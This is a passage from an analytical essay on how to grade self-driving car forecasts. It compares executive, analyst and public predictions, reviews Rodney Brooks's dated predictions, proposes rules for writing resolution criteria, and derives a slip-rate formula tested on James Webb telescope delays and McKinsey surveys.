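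The longest list of such forecasts is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 paper by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. They use it to argue that AI takes longer to become reliable than early demonstrations suggest. Of the 31 predictions of self-driving cars in their table, made between 1940 and 2023, they grade 27 "overoptimistic" and four "unknown". Eight of the 31 are Musk's. Excluding those leaves 20 overoptimistic and three unknown.

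The later predictions in the table have shorter horizons. The five made between 1940 and 1973 were for 15 or 20 years ahead, while the 19 made between 2012 and 2017 were typically for four or five years ahead. All five of the earlier predictions were also wrong, despite their longer horizons.

Three of the four forecasts listed as unknown in the table have since reached their target dates. Musk's forecast for 2023 was a miss. The other two are Jaguar and Land Rover's 2014 forecast for 2024 and the US secretary of transportation's 2010 forecast for 2025. The fourth, which Uber's chief executive made in 2015 for 2030, is still open.

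The grades for the two predictions that are not Musk's depend on a note below the table, in which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they took "widespread" or "available for sale" to be implicit in some of the predictions. They add that for readers who don't, testing and pilot taxi programs may make some of them true. The secretary was wrong if he meant cars that people could buy, but if he meant that driverless cars would be carrying people somewhere in the country, his prediction came true about five years before his deadline.

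The looser reading could help only forecasts about the technology in general, such as one that a Stanford University committee on AI made in 2016 for 2020. A Waymo taxi in Phoenix doesn't fulfill a forecast about BMW's production line or Lyft's trips, because those forecasts were about what one company would do.

The row for the 1973 survey of AI experts deserves a different grade on any reading. A quarter of the experts expected self-driving cars by 1993. They were wrong, but the result isn't evidence against the other three quarters, who may have given later dates or none.

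The predictions in the table are also not fully independent of one another. Seven of them date from 2016, and all seven named a year from 2019 to 2021. They came from Baidu, Volkswagen, Ford, BMW, Lyft, the Stanford committee, and the suppliers Delphi and Mobileye together. These forecasters were reading the same news and watching one another, so their seven misses are weaker evidence than seven independent misses would be.

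Brooks has a second list, a chart of 20 predictions by industry executives that he put together in 2017 and reviews every January. By the start of 2026, 18 had passed their dates, and he finds that none of those 18 had come true, even late. By his strict standard, a taxi that calls on remote staff for help is not driverless. The two lists draw on the same industry in the same years, so adding their misses together would probably count some forecasts twice.

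Both lists have the same selection problem as lists of Musk's forecasts. Levin said in October 2015 that most auto executives had predicted a commercial autonomous car was "a decade or more away". They were right, because no such car was on sale ten years later. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table, only two forecasts from 2014 and 2015 have horizons that long, one from Jaguar and Land Rover and one from Uber. If Levin described the industry accurately, the table leaves out most of the cautious majority, and 27 of 31 overstates how often people in the business were wrong. Some carmakers seem to have become less cautious soon afterward, perhaps because of Google, whose progress Levin said had "lit a fire under" them.

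### Market forecasts

Analysts usually predict a quantity, such as cars on the road or revenue, rather than when the first self-driving car will arrive. In 2016 the news site Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. According to Gizmodo, it added that not all of them would be fully autonomous. This makes the number almost impossible to check, because it's unclear how much automation a car needed to be counted. In the same forecast, Business Insider predicted that cars able to complete any trip without help would debut in 2019, which did not happen. In a 2020 story, the site suggested that total autonomy could be "decades" away. Its estimate had moved from three years away to decades away in four years, a much larger revision than any of Musk's.

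Forecasts in dollars are easier to check before their target date. The trade publication WardsAuto quotes a forecast by the research firm Global Market Insights that the robotaxi market will grow from $400 million in 2023 to about $45.7 billion in 2030, or by roughly 92% a year. At that rate, the market would have been worth about $1.5 billion in 2025.

Waymo's revenue and McKinsey's ride counts allow an estimate of the real figure. Brooks puts Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year at the end of 2025. If Waymo provided nearly all of the US rides that McKinsey counts, it earned about $15 a ride. McKinsey counts just over 700,000 rides a week worldwide, which would bring in about $550 million a year at the same price. The true total was probably lower, because rides in China cost less. Unless Global Market Insights was counting more than fares, the market was little more than a third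 of the predicted size, and revenue would have to more than double every year to reach the 2030 figure.

Not every analyst was too optimistic. In 2017 McKinsey predicted that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, that companies would at first confine them to specific areas and uses, and that proving them safe might take years. Gizmodo, which quotes the passage, calls it "remarkably prescient". Waymo's Phoenix service met the forecast in 2020, two years before the five years were up.

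A newer forecast may turn out to be too cautious. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) was meant to give a more grounded timeline to 2035. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles*, it predicts that robotaxis will be present in large numbers in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the US. Waymo alone was operating in 14 cities nine years before that deadline. Whether the forecast proves too low depends partly on how many cars count as "large numbers", and an auditor would have to define that now.

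### McKinsey's surveys of the industry

Surveys collect the views of many people who have no audience to impress, whereas a single executive may be speaking for effect. Every two years since 2021, McKinsey has asked people in the self-driving business to predict dates. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* covers the 2021 round, which surveyed 75 executives from carmakers, transport firms and software companies. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* covers the 2023 round, and *Where to next?* covers the 2025 round, which had 91 respondents.

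The 2025 article restates some results from 2023, so the table gives both versions. Here, "pilot" means a system that drives the car, as in "autopilot", not a trial.

| Milestone | 2021 round | 2023 round, 2023 article | 2023 round, 2025 article | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 highway pilot in private cars | 2024 or 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Level 4 urban pilot in private cars | Not given | Not given | 2030 | 2032 |
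| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2030 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Fully autonomous trucking | 2026 or later | 2028 to 2031 | 2031 | 2032 |

According to McKinsey, predicted dates slipped by an average of two to three years between the 2021 and 2023 survey rounds, and by one to two years between the 2023 and 2025 rounds. Since the rounds were two years apart, the slip rate was between 1 and 1.5 at first and then between 0.5 and 1. A slip rate of 1 or more means that the event is no closer than before, so respondents in 2023 were, on average, at least as far from their predicted dates as those in 2021. Between 2023 and 2025, the average time remaining shrank by at most a year.

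The robotaxi figures are inconsistent. The 2025 article says that experts now expect large-scale robotaxis in 2030 "rather than 2029", but the 2023 article had already given 2030. The date therefore slipped by one year according to the 2025 article, but comparing it with the 2023 figure gives a slip rate of zero. The discrepancy may only be due to rounding, but it matters because it is as large as the change McKinsey reports.

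Other differences between the rounds make small changes in the predicted dates hard to interpret. The respondents were not a fixed panel. In 2021, people at start-ups gave earlier dates than people at established companies, so a round with fewer start-ups would produce later dates even if nobody had changed their mind. The wording also changed, from the first "at-scale" rollouts in 2021 to a "global rollout" in 2025, which is harder to achieve and would come later.

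Another weakness of the 2021 answers for robotaxis and trucks is that "2026 or later" has no upper limit, so it is consistent with every later revision and can be wrong only if the event comes early. The forecast for highway pilots had an upper limit, and it proved wrong. By the 2025 round, respondents expected robotaxis, not privately owned cars, to be the first commercial use of Level 4.

The surveyed experts also came to expect less automation in private cars. The share who expected the mass market to move toward Level 3 or higher fell from 52% in 2023 to 39% in 2025. The largest group in 2025, 49%, thought the mass market in 2035 would center on advanced driver assistance, in which the driver still supervises.

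### What the public and outside specialists expected

The largest set of public forecasts comes from Bazilinskyy and colleagues, who ran 15 online surveys between June 2014 and January 2019. The surveys were mostly about other aspects of driving, but in each one the researchers asked respondents what year most cars would be able to drive fully automatically in their country. Usable answers came from 18,970 people in 128 countries.

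The median answer was 2030 in 11 of the surveys and never later than 2035. Taken at face value, the public kept its date for four and a half years, more steadily than any company in this record, while the time remaining fell from about 16 years to 11. But the most optimistic answers moved later. Between 15% and 22% of respondents answered "2020" in the surveys of 2014 to 2016, compared with only 3% to 5% in 2018. The 25th percentile rose from between 2020 and 2025 in the first surveys to 2030 by 2018.

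By late 2018 it was obvious that most cars would not be driving themselves in just over a year, so abandoning the 2020 date took little insight. People may also have chosen 2030 because it is a round number. Among people surveyed more than once, 39.4% gave a later year in their last survey than in their first, 35.3% gave an earlier one and 25.3% gave the same year. The net shift toward later dates was small, and many of the answers appear to have been guesses.

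The mix of countries also changed between surveys. Respondents from Venezuela rose from 2% of the first survey to 41% of the last, although Bazilinskyy and colleagues found that "2020" became a less common answer within individual countries too. Most of the surveys included no definition of fully automatic driving, so some people may have had driver assistance in mind. Respondents who had heard of Google's driverless car or Tesla's Autopilot gave earlier dates than those who hadn't.

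The 2030 deadline has not passed, but the public's median prediction is almost certainly too early, because new equipment takes a long time to spread through all the cars on the road. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, went on sale in 1995, but most registered vehicles in the US did not have it until 2015.

Motional (2021), a robotaxi developer, surveyed 1,000 American consumers in September 2021, and half of them believed that driverless vehicles would be available in their communities within five years. When the five years ended in September 2026, that belief was largely correct for people in Waymo's 14 cities but wrong for most of the country. Respondents were forecasting for their own communities, so the survey has no single outcome to score.

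People who worked on transport were more cautious than the public. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of 217 people at a conference on automated vehicles, in which the median prediction was that fully automated driving would reach the US market in 2030. The public expected most cars to be fully automated by that same year, which is a much harder milestone. In another 2014 survey, of 3,500 transport professionals in London, about half expected Level 4 cars to be commonplace on British roads by 2050, and 30% said this would never happen. Steven Shladover, a pioneer of the field, said in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075.

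Bazilinskyy and colleagues also put their survey question to 38 students and staff at their technical university in the Netherlands. The median answer was 2040, compared with 2028 among Dutch respondents to the online surveys. The group was tiny, but its later date is consistent with the surveys of professionals.

### Which forecasters came closest

No group can yet be called the most accurate, because they forecast different events and the most cautious dates are still in the future. Shladover's 2075 could prove further off than BMW's 2021 if a car that can drive anywhere goes on sale in the next few years. Comparing forecasters event by event is fairer.

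The first driverless taxis open to the public arrived in October 2020. McKinsey's analysts predicted this well in 2017, while Brin was three years too early. In December 2026, an ordinary buyer still could not own a car that drives itself without supervision, so the executives who named 2019 to 2021 were at least five years too early. The unnamed majority in Levin's article was right to expect a wait of ten years or more, and Ford's technical chief was right about 2025. The conference attendees' prediction of 2030 remains possible. The London professionals will almost certainly be closer than the public on when most cars on the road will drive themselves.

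Most of the forecasts that came true were for something less ambitious than a car that could drive itself everywhere. Urmson's later forecast and McKinsey's were for limited areas, and Honda's was for a lower level of automation. These forecasters had not tried to predict when a car would drive itself everywhere, so their success doesn't show they were any better at predicting that.

Commercial interest explains only some of the differences. Bazilinskyy and colleagues warn that carmakers' predictions may be unreliable because they want to sell the cars. But the online respondents had nothing to sell and were more optimistic than the professionals, and the Stanford committee missed its date too. Enthusiastic news coverage would explain the public's optimism better than commercial interest does.

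Musk was somewhat more optimistic than his peers at first, and the difference grew later. His two forecasts from 2015 to 2017 in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table have two-year horizons, the shortest of any made before 2018; three to five years was normal then. Every prediction in the table from 2018 onward is his, which exaggerates the contrast, because other companies, including Nissan, were still giving dates in 2018. But by 2019 Ford's chief executive had conceded that the industry's dates were too early. In 2021 Musk was still saying "this year", while McKinsey's respondents expected private cars to drive themselves on highways in three or four years and robotaxis to reach large scale in five or more.

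## Deciding whether the predicted event has happened

After recording a forecast correctly, an auditor still has to decide whether and when the predicted event happened. Suppose someone predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would arrive by the end of 2020. The table compares that forecast with five events that people might mean by "self-driving cars will arrive".

| Event | Date reached | How the forecast did |
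|---|---|---|
| Paid rides with nobody in the driver's seat, in one district | 8 October 2020 (Waymo, suburbs of Phoenix) | Right, with 12 weeks to spare |
| Pick-up and drop-off at any address across most of a large US city | 25 June 2024 (Waymo, San Francisco) | Three and a half years too early |
| Public service in ten US metropolitan areas | Between January and August 2026 (Waymo) | More than five years too early |
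| A privately owned car that drives unsupervised | Not yet | Almost six years too early so far |
| Driving on any road in any weather | Not yet | Almost six years too early so far |

### How firm the dates are

On 8 October 2020, Waymo (2020) announced that the general public could ride in its driverless cars in the Phoenix area. A few hundred selected customers had been riding in them since the summer of 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). An auditor who counts those rides would date the event more than a year earlier. The later date is easier to defend, because the early riders had signed agreements not to discuss their rides publicly, which made the rides hard for outsiders to check.

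Other companies reached this point much later. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without a monitor in January 2026. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. It was already giving free rides in 2025, so its date depends on whether free rides count.

The second event has three possible dates in San Francisco. According to Waymo (2023), thousands of residents across all neighborhoods had been using its driverless cars since late 2022. In August 2023 California's utilities regulator allowed the company to charge for those rides. In June 2024 Waymo dropped its waiting list and announced that anyone could hail a ride across the city at any hour (Waymo, 2024). The table uses the last date because most residents could not simply book a car before then, but a forecaster who had said 2023 could fairly object.

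According to Axios' *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco* (2024), San Francisco was the second US city, after Phoenix, where anyone could book a Waymo ride. Waymo's zone around Phoenix included several suburbs but left out much of the city, which is about eleven times the size of San Francisco. The service also covered only part of Los Angeles. When it opened to everyone there in November 2024, its zone was nearly 80 square miles (Waymo, 2024), about a sixth of the city's area.

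The third event requires a count of cities, and the published counts differ. Waymo had five at the start of 2026. On 1 September it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 according to *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Compton and Holt, 2026). In *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, the technology writer Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas on the same day, but the Bloomberg breakdown he reproduces lists eleven besides the three new ones, which also makes 14. Waymo must therefore have passed ten before September. In October the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent, put the total at 15.

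Some of these differences come from how people draw the boundaries. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists eight places where Tesla was operating without a supervisor in November 2026: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. The US Census Bureau treats Dallas and Fort Worth as one metropolitan area, which would reduce Tesla's count to seven. It treats San Francisco and San Jose as two, which would raise Waymo's count from 14 to 15 because Waymo serves both.

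"Public" also has more than one meaning. The September launches gradually admitted people who had signed up for access. Starting on 14 October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). If all ten areas must be open to anyone, Waymo may have reached the third event as late as October.

No customer can yet use their own car without supervision. Under a loosely written criterion, though, the predicted event might already have happened, either in March 2021 with Honda's Level 3 car or in June 2025 with Tesla's single factory delivery.

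The fifth event is the easiest to grade because, as Brooks noted in January 2026, no company claims to have reached Level 5. He added that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow. Waymo has since opened in Denver, where its first winter of public service is just beginning. Ordinary roads can also be a problem. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and kept them off for more than two months.

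### How big the services are

Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in October 2026. About 70% of them were in California, where it gave about 357,000 a week in September, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The estimates that Herger reproduces put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and only a few dozen in San Antonio, but a count of cities gives the two equal weight.

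Tesla looks much closer to Waymo if you count cities rather than miles driven. By October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor since January. Waymo drove ten times as far in California alone between July and September, though Hubbard found that 47.9% of those miles had no passenger.

Tesla's service area is larger than Waymo's in some places. Its cars began carrying passengers in San Antonio on 9 November (CultureMap San Antonio, *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio*, 2026). In *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio*, Schock (2026) reports that the zone measured about 274 square miles, against 59 for Waymo, but warns that riders elsewhere in Texas have often been able to book only part of the area Tesla advertises. In October, Waymo announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five markets. Lambert (2026) compares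 that addition to Tesla's entire Houston zone in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

Vehicle registrations also don't show how many driverless cars are in service, because a registered car has permission to operate but may be sitting in a parking lot. On 10 November, Tesla overtook Waymo in driverless vehicles registered in Texas, by 1,302 to 1,297. Bloomberg had estimated in September that Waymo had only about 500 cars in its four Texas cities, so either the fleet more than doubled in ten weeks or many of the registered cars were not in service.

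Zoox, the smallest of the three, runs in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In the summer of 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) described its San Francisco service as still not really available to the public.

### A skeptic who was too pessimistic

Failed forecasts are usually optimistic, so the same rules are worth applying to a pessimist. Rodney Brooks co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot and once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. On 1 January 2018, he published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year.

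Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" before 2032, even in a restricted area. His only comment was that Uber, Lyft and conventional taxis could already pick up and drop off passengers this way. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) repeats the forecast. Neither version mentions staff helping the cars remotely.

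In his January 2025 review, Brooks (2025) wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had forecast, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than mark the forecast wrong. It covers cases where something seems to have happened early but companies have not delivered what they originally promised.

Brooks's main reason is *remote assistance*, in which staff outside the car give it information or suggest a path when it sends a request for help. When he made the forecast, he says, people understood a self-driving car to be one that drove to its destination with no further human input. Waymo's staff don't use a steering wheel or pedals, but they can tell a car to move into the next lane and go around a stopped truck. He also mentions gig workers who close doors that passengers have left open. He thinks this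 help matters because robotaxis were supposed to save the cost of a driver, and every person who helps them reduces the saving and slows their spread.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 gave him a good example. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that this was safe. The cars came to more than 7,000 dark lights that day, the requests piled up, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections until the company suspended service.

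Even so, there is a strong case for marking the forecast wrong. SAE International's standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Staff may advise a Level 4 car as long as the system does the driving, so Brooks is mistaken that Level 4 rules out this kind of help. In January 2024 he wrote that, unless Waymo clearly said otherwise, one must assume that people were intervening in its cars as they had in Cruise's. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) had already stated that no human driver was controlling the cars, "either in the vehicle or remotely", which denies remote driving but not remote advice.

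Brooks also seems to have overestimated how often the cars need help. In January 2025 he cited reports of an intervention every one to two miles, and a year later he put it at every few miles. According to Hubbard, Waymo reported 161,824 remote-assistance stops to the California regulator for the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one every 200 miles, or one every 25 rides. These figures are more recent than his and may leave out questions that staff answered while a car kept moving, so the comparison isn't exact. But the omissions would have to be enormous to explain a roughly hundredfold difference.

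The numbers also weaken his economic argument. The California total is about 73 stops an hour. If each took five minutes, which is a guess, about six people would be busy at any one time, for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars. Waymo needs more staff than that to cover busy periods, and the power cut showed what happens when too many cars need help at once, but it still needs far fewer than one driver per car.

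Brooks has a better objection, because it rests on the word "arbitrary", which he used in 2018 to describe the locations. Waymo chooses where to pick him up, rarely drops him right at his house, and has sometimes left him half a block away in the rain. If a taxi must stop at the exact door, the event had not fully happened for him by January 2026, and the second date in the table would be wrong too. But few people would say that a city lacks a taxi service because the cars stop half a block from some addresses.

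His own later grading supports the same conclusion. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In the summer of 2026 he decided to count services with remote assistance toward the 50, although he had originally meant "really driverless". If those services count toward the 50, they should also count in San Francisco, which would make his 2032 forecast about eight years too pessimistic.

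Some of his readers had noticed the problem earlier. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion thread about that year's review, one reader complained that the criterion was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Another suggested using an outside forecasting site such as Metaculus.

### The forecasts that held

Brooks did better on most of his other predictions:

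| Prediction | Not before | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo in Phoenix's suburbs, October 2020; Cruise in San Francisco, June 2022 | Held, unless Phoenix's suburbs count as a major city |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Held |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Almost certain to hold |
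| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | About 15 by October 2026 | Very likely to hold |
| A new "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023, and by 2027 at the latest | Large language models, 2023 | Held |

Brooks declared the 50-city forecast correct about 18 months early, arguing that Waymo could not go from ten cities to 50 in a single year. Waymo had reached about 15 by October 2026, so it would still have to more than triple that number in 2027. Including the other companies hardly changes this, because Tesla and Zoox add only Fort Worth and Las Vegas to Waymo's 14 named cities. He will probably be right, but it would be better to leave the entry open until the date arrives.

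"No earlier than" forecasts are also easier to get right than they look because, like the "2026 or later" answers in McKinsey's survey, they have no latest date. Brooks's electric-car forecast will count as a success even though he now calls it wildly optimistic. He acknowledges this, saying he expects to check off two predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong". His forecast about AI was more impressive because it also had a latest date and could have failed in either direction.

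An outside reviewer can miss these points by accepting the forecaster's own definitions. In January 2024, Hiltzik wrote in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that Brooks's predictions had held up "very well", and repeated Brooks's view that nobody had yet deployed a self-driving car. Five months earlier, Waymo had received permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco.

### His verdict on Tesla

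On 1 January 2026 Brooks wrote that only Waymo and Zoox would determine whether self-driving cars succeeded in the US, and that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". His reasons included the monitors still riding in Tesla's Austin cars and the company's missed targets for new cities. He thought a robotaxi with no steering wheel was years from realistic deployment and said he would not be surprised if it never came.

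Tesla began removing the monitors that month. It opened in Dallas and Houston in April without supervisors, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September, eight months after he said such a car was years away. Fort Worth and San Antonio followed in November.

He was clearly wrong about the Cybercab. His statement about "a real service" is harder to grade because he never said how large or reliable a real service had to be. He could point to Tesla's low mileage and to complaints about long waits and misplaced drop-offs, and his ranking of Waymo first has held up. But Tesla was evidently on some path to a real service, since it takes passengers in eight cities with no supervisor in the car.

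That summer he still excluded Tesla from his 50-city count, writing that its taxis all had human drivers in them or following in a chase car. His stated rule excludes services with a safety driver in either front seat. If he applied it consistently, he would exclude Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area but count those in Texas and Florida.

### Writing the criterion first

Most of these arguments would have been shorter if the forecaster had written a fuller resolution criterion at the start. The following rules cover the gaps that caused the most trouble:

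1. Say who must be able to use the service: invited customers, people on a waiting list or anyone. In San Diego the second and third of those groups got access six weeks apart.
2. Define the area with a number and a named map, such as ten metropolitan areas on the Census Bureau's list. Count only the places where a rider can actually book.
3. State what people may do, inside the car and outside it. Remote steering, remote advice and a worker who closes a door each need a separate yes or no.
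4. Set a minimum size and a minimum duration. Cruise had a driverless service in San Francisco and then lost it, and a single delivery trip does not make a product.
5. Try the wording on things that already exist. If an airport shuttle on an enclosed track satisfies it, rewrite it.
6. Give any "no earlier than" forecast a latest date as well, so that it can fail in both directions.
7. Name the evidence in advance and let someone other than the forecaster apply it. If the original wording later seems unfair, publish a second grade next to the first and keep both.

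Tesla plans to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars by June 2027, so there is still time to write a criterion for it. It could read: "By 30 June 2027, at least 1,000 US customers can ride in their own Teslas on public roads inside the company's robotaxi zones, with nobody in the car responsible for watching the road or stopping the car. Staff may advise a car remotely but may not steer it. The feature remains available for the next 90 days. Tesla's release notes and filings settle the number of customers, and test rides by two independent news outlets settle the rest."

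The threshold of 1,000 customers is arbitrary, and anyone who thinks 100 would be enough should say so now. A regulator's refusal would count as a miss, because Tesla's head of AI did not make the date conditional on regulatory approval. The auditor could not record a success before 28 September 2027, when the 90 days run out.

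## Measuring how fast a predicted date moves

An auditor who has several dated forecasts of one event can measure how quickly the predicted date moves. It helps to first plot the date each forecast was made on the horizontal axis and the date it predicted on the vertical axis, using the same scale for both.

A diagonal line marks the points where the predicted date equals the date of the forecast, and a forecast's height above it is its horizon. If a forecaster keeps the same predicted date, the forecasts form a flat line that meets the diagonal on that date, when the event is due. If the forecaster has a rolling horizon, the forecasts run parallel to the diagonal and never meet it. The forecasts of the invented delivery-van analyst would run parallel to the diagonal from 2018 to 2019 and stay flat from 2019 to 2020.

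Project managers use this chart, usually called milestone trend analysis, to track their own deadlines. In *What is a Milestone Trend Analysis?*, a guide from the software company microTOOL, a horizontal line means that a milestone is on schedule and a rising line means a delay. *Milestone Trend Analysis Section* (2025), a help page for Oracle's planning software, uses the same axes and recommends the graph for forecasting finish dates from past data. Another common name is the slip chart, and O'Reilly's *Schedule Control*, a chapter of a project management handbook, lists it among the standard tools. Some versions swap the axes. In Oracle's *Milestones Slip Chart*, the estimated finish dates run along the top, so a slipping task moves sideways instead of upward.

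### From slip rate to arrival date

The slip rate, *s*, is the slope of the line on this chart:

*s* = (years by which the predicted date moved) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

Suppose a forecaster's horizon today is *h* years, and the date keeps slipping at a constant rate *s*. After *T* years, the predicted date will be *h* + *sT* years from today. The event arrives when the calendar catches up with that date, so *T* = *h* + *sT*, which gives:

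*T* = *h* ÷ (1 − *s*)

Adding up the waits gives the same answer. While someone waits the promised *h* years, the date slips by *sh* years. While they wait those, it slips by another *s*²*h* years. With a horizon of four years and a slip rate of 0.5, the waits are four years, two years, one year, six months and so on, which add up to eight years. With a slip rate of 1, every wait is as long as the first, so the total has no limit and the event never arrives.

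Over two years, the delivery-van analyst moved her predicted date one year later, so her slip rate was 0.5. Her horizon in January 2020 was two years. The formula adjusts that to four years, which puts the arrival in January 2024.

| Slip rate | Line on the chart | Real wait when the forecaster says "one year" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flat | 1 year |
| 0.5 | Half as steep as the diagonal | 2 years |
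| 0.8 | Rising | 5 years |
| 0.9 | Rising | 10 years |
| 0.95 | Almost parallel to the diagonal | 20 years |
| 1 | Parallel to the diagonal | No arrival |
| Above 1 | Steeper than the diagonal | No arrival, and the horizon grows |

Small errors in the slip rate hardly matter when the rate is low, but they matter a lot when it is high. Raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 adds less than a month to a one-year wait, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds ten years.

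### A test on the James Webb Space Telescope

The formula assumes that a date will keep slipping at the same rate. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope is a good test of that assumption because its launch date slipped for two decades before the telescope launched. In 1998, NASA planned to launch it in 2007. By the end of June 2018, the planned date was 30 March 2021.

A few days later the cartoonist Randall Munroe published a slip chart of the telescope, xkcd's *JWST Delays* (comic number 2014). Explain xkcd's *2014*, a fan-written guide to the comic, lists the data. Munroe fitted a straight line to 15 planned launch dates, starting with one from 1997. The slope was about two-thirds, and the line met the diagonal at a point he labeled "Late 2026?" His caption was "Look, at least the slope is less than one." The arrival formula gives a similar date. The horizon in June 2018 was 2.76 years, and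 dividing that by one minus the slope, or one-third, gives 8.3 years, which would have put the launch in the fall of 2026.

The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, almost five years earlier than the line predicted. NASA's date was nine months too early. After June 2018, the date moved by about 0.74 years in 3.5 years, a slip rate of 0.21, less than a third of the earlier rate.

The rate probably fell because NASA had finished building the telescope and was testing it, so fewer things could still go wrong. Gregory Robinson also took over the program in 2018, and under him the share of work finished on time reportedly rose from 50% to 95%. Munroe had joked in the text attached to his comic that delays "should get less likely closer to the launch" but that measurements in early 2020 would show them accelerating. The pandemic did cause another delay that year, but the overall rate of delay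 still fell, as the astronomers in his joke had expected.

The telescope's date had also moved in jumps. In 2011 NASA set the launch for October 2018, more than a decade later than it had projected in 1999, according to *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. NASA kept that date for about six years, so the slip rate from 2011 to 2016 was zero. Then, in less than a year, NASA moved the date three times, by 29 months in all, for a slip rate above 2. Munroe's slip rate of two-thirds is an average over 20 years and doesn't describe either period well.

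An official date may not be the date anyone expects, either. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020) reported in January 2020 that the project was working toward a March 2021 launch but gave itself only a 12% chance of launching by then. The chart of official dates was flat at the time, although the project's median date must have been later than March 2021. Six months later, NASA moved the official date to October 2021. An auditor who can get median dates should plot those and keep them on a separate line from targets.

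Fitting a curve instead of a straight line can make the projection worse. A comment on NASA Watch's *Two Ways of Looking at Webb Space Telescope Delays* recalls a similar plot on an office door at Berkeley, shortly before the Hubble Space Telescope launched. A straight line fitted to the data gave a launch much later than the official date, and a quadratic curve never reached a launch.

Even a slip rate of 1 does not mean that the event will never happen. One reader of Explain xkcd listed the planned opening dates of Berlin's new airport, which moved from 2011 (as of 2006) to 2022 (as of 2017). The date slipped 11 years in 11 years, so the formula gives no opening date. Another reader replied that by December 2017 the planned date was October 2020, and the airport did open that month. The formula assumes that past slippage will continue, and in these cases it didn't.

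### Three projections from McKinsey's surveys

McKinsey's surveys of people in the self-driving business allow the same calculation for events that have not happened yet. The dates below come from McKinsey's 2025 article, which compares that year's answers with those from 2023.

| Milestone | Date given in 2023 | Date given in 2025 | Slip rate | Horizon in 2025 | Projected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
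| Robotaxis at large scale | 2029 | 2030 | 0.5 | 5 years | 2035 |
| Fully autonomous trucking | 2031 | 2032 | 0.5 | 7 years | 2039 |
| Level 4 urban driving in private cars | 2030 | 2032 | 1 | 7 years | None |

These projections are much less certain than they look, because the surveys were only two years apart and the dates are whole years. If McKinsey rounded to the nearest year, the unrounded robotaxi date could have moved by anywhere from almost zero to almost two years. Its slip rate could then be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the projected arrival anywhere from 2030 to never. The urban driving date is subject to the same rounding error, so its slip rate could be as low as 0.5, which would put arrival in 2039.

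McKinsey's original article on the 2023 survey changes two of the results. It already gave 2030 for robotaxis, so that date did not slip, and the projected arrival moves from 2035 to 2030. It gave a range of 2028 to 2031 for trucking, but the 2025 article compares its new date only with the late end. Measured from the middle of the range, the trucking date slipped 2.5 years in two years, a slip rate of 1.25, so trucking has no projected arrival either.

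Another survey would help, but the projections would still depend heavily on a single answer. Suppose McKinsey repeats the survey in 2027 and an auditor measures from the 2029 date given in 2023. If respondents still say 2030 for robotaxis, the slip rate over the four years is 0.25 and the projected arrival is 2031. If they say 2032, the slip rate is 0.75 and the projected arrival is 2047.

Using the slip rate to describe the surveys is therefore safer than planning around the projected years. Respondents' dates have been slipping, so a company that needs robotaxis at large scale in 2030 should have a plan in case they arrive later.

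### Tesla's slip rate

Tesla's record covers more than a decade, so rounding has less effect on the slip rate itself. In December 2015, Musk forecast complete autonomy for the end of 2017. Tesla's October 2026 forecast for customers' cars was for the second quarter of 2027. In calendar years, the predicted date moved ten years in 10.8 years, a slip rate of about 0.92. If "2027" means the end of that year, the horizon in October 2026 was about 14 months, and the formula gives an arrival in 2042.

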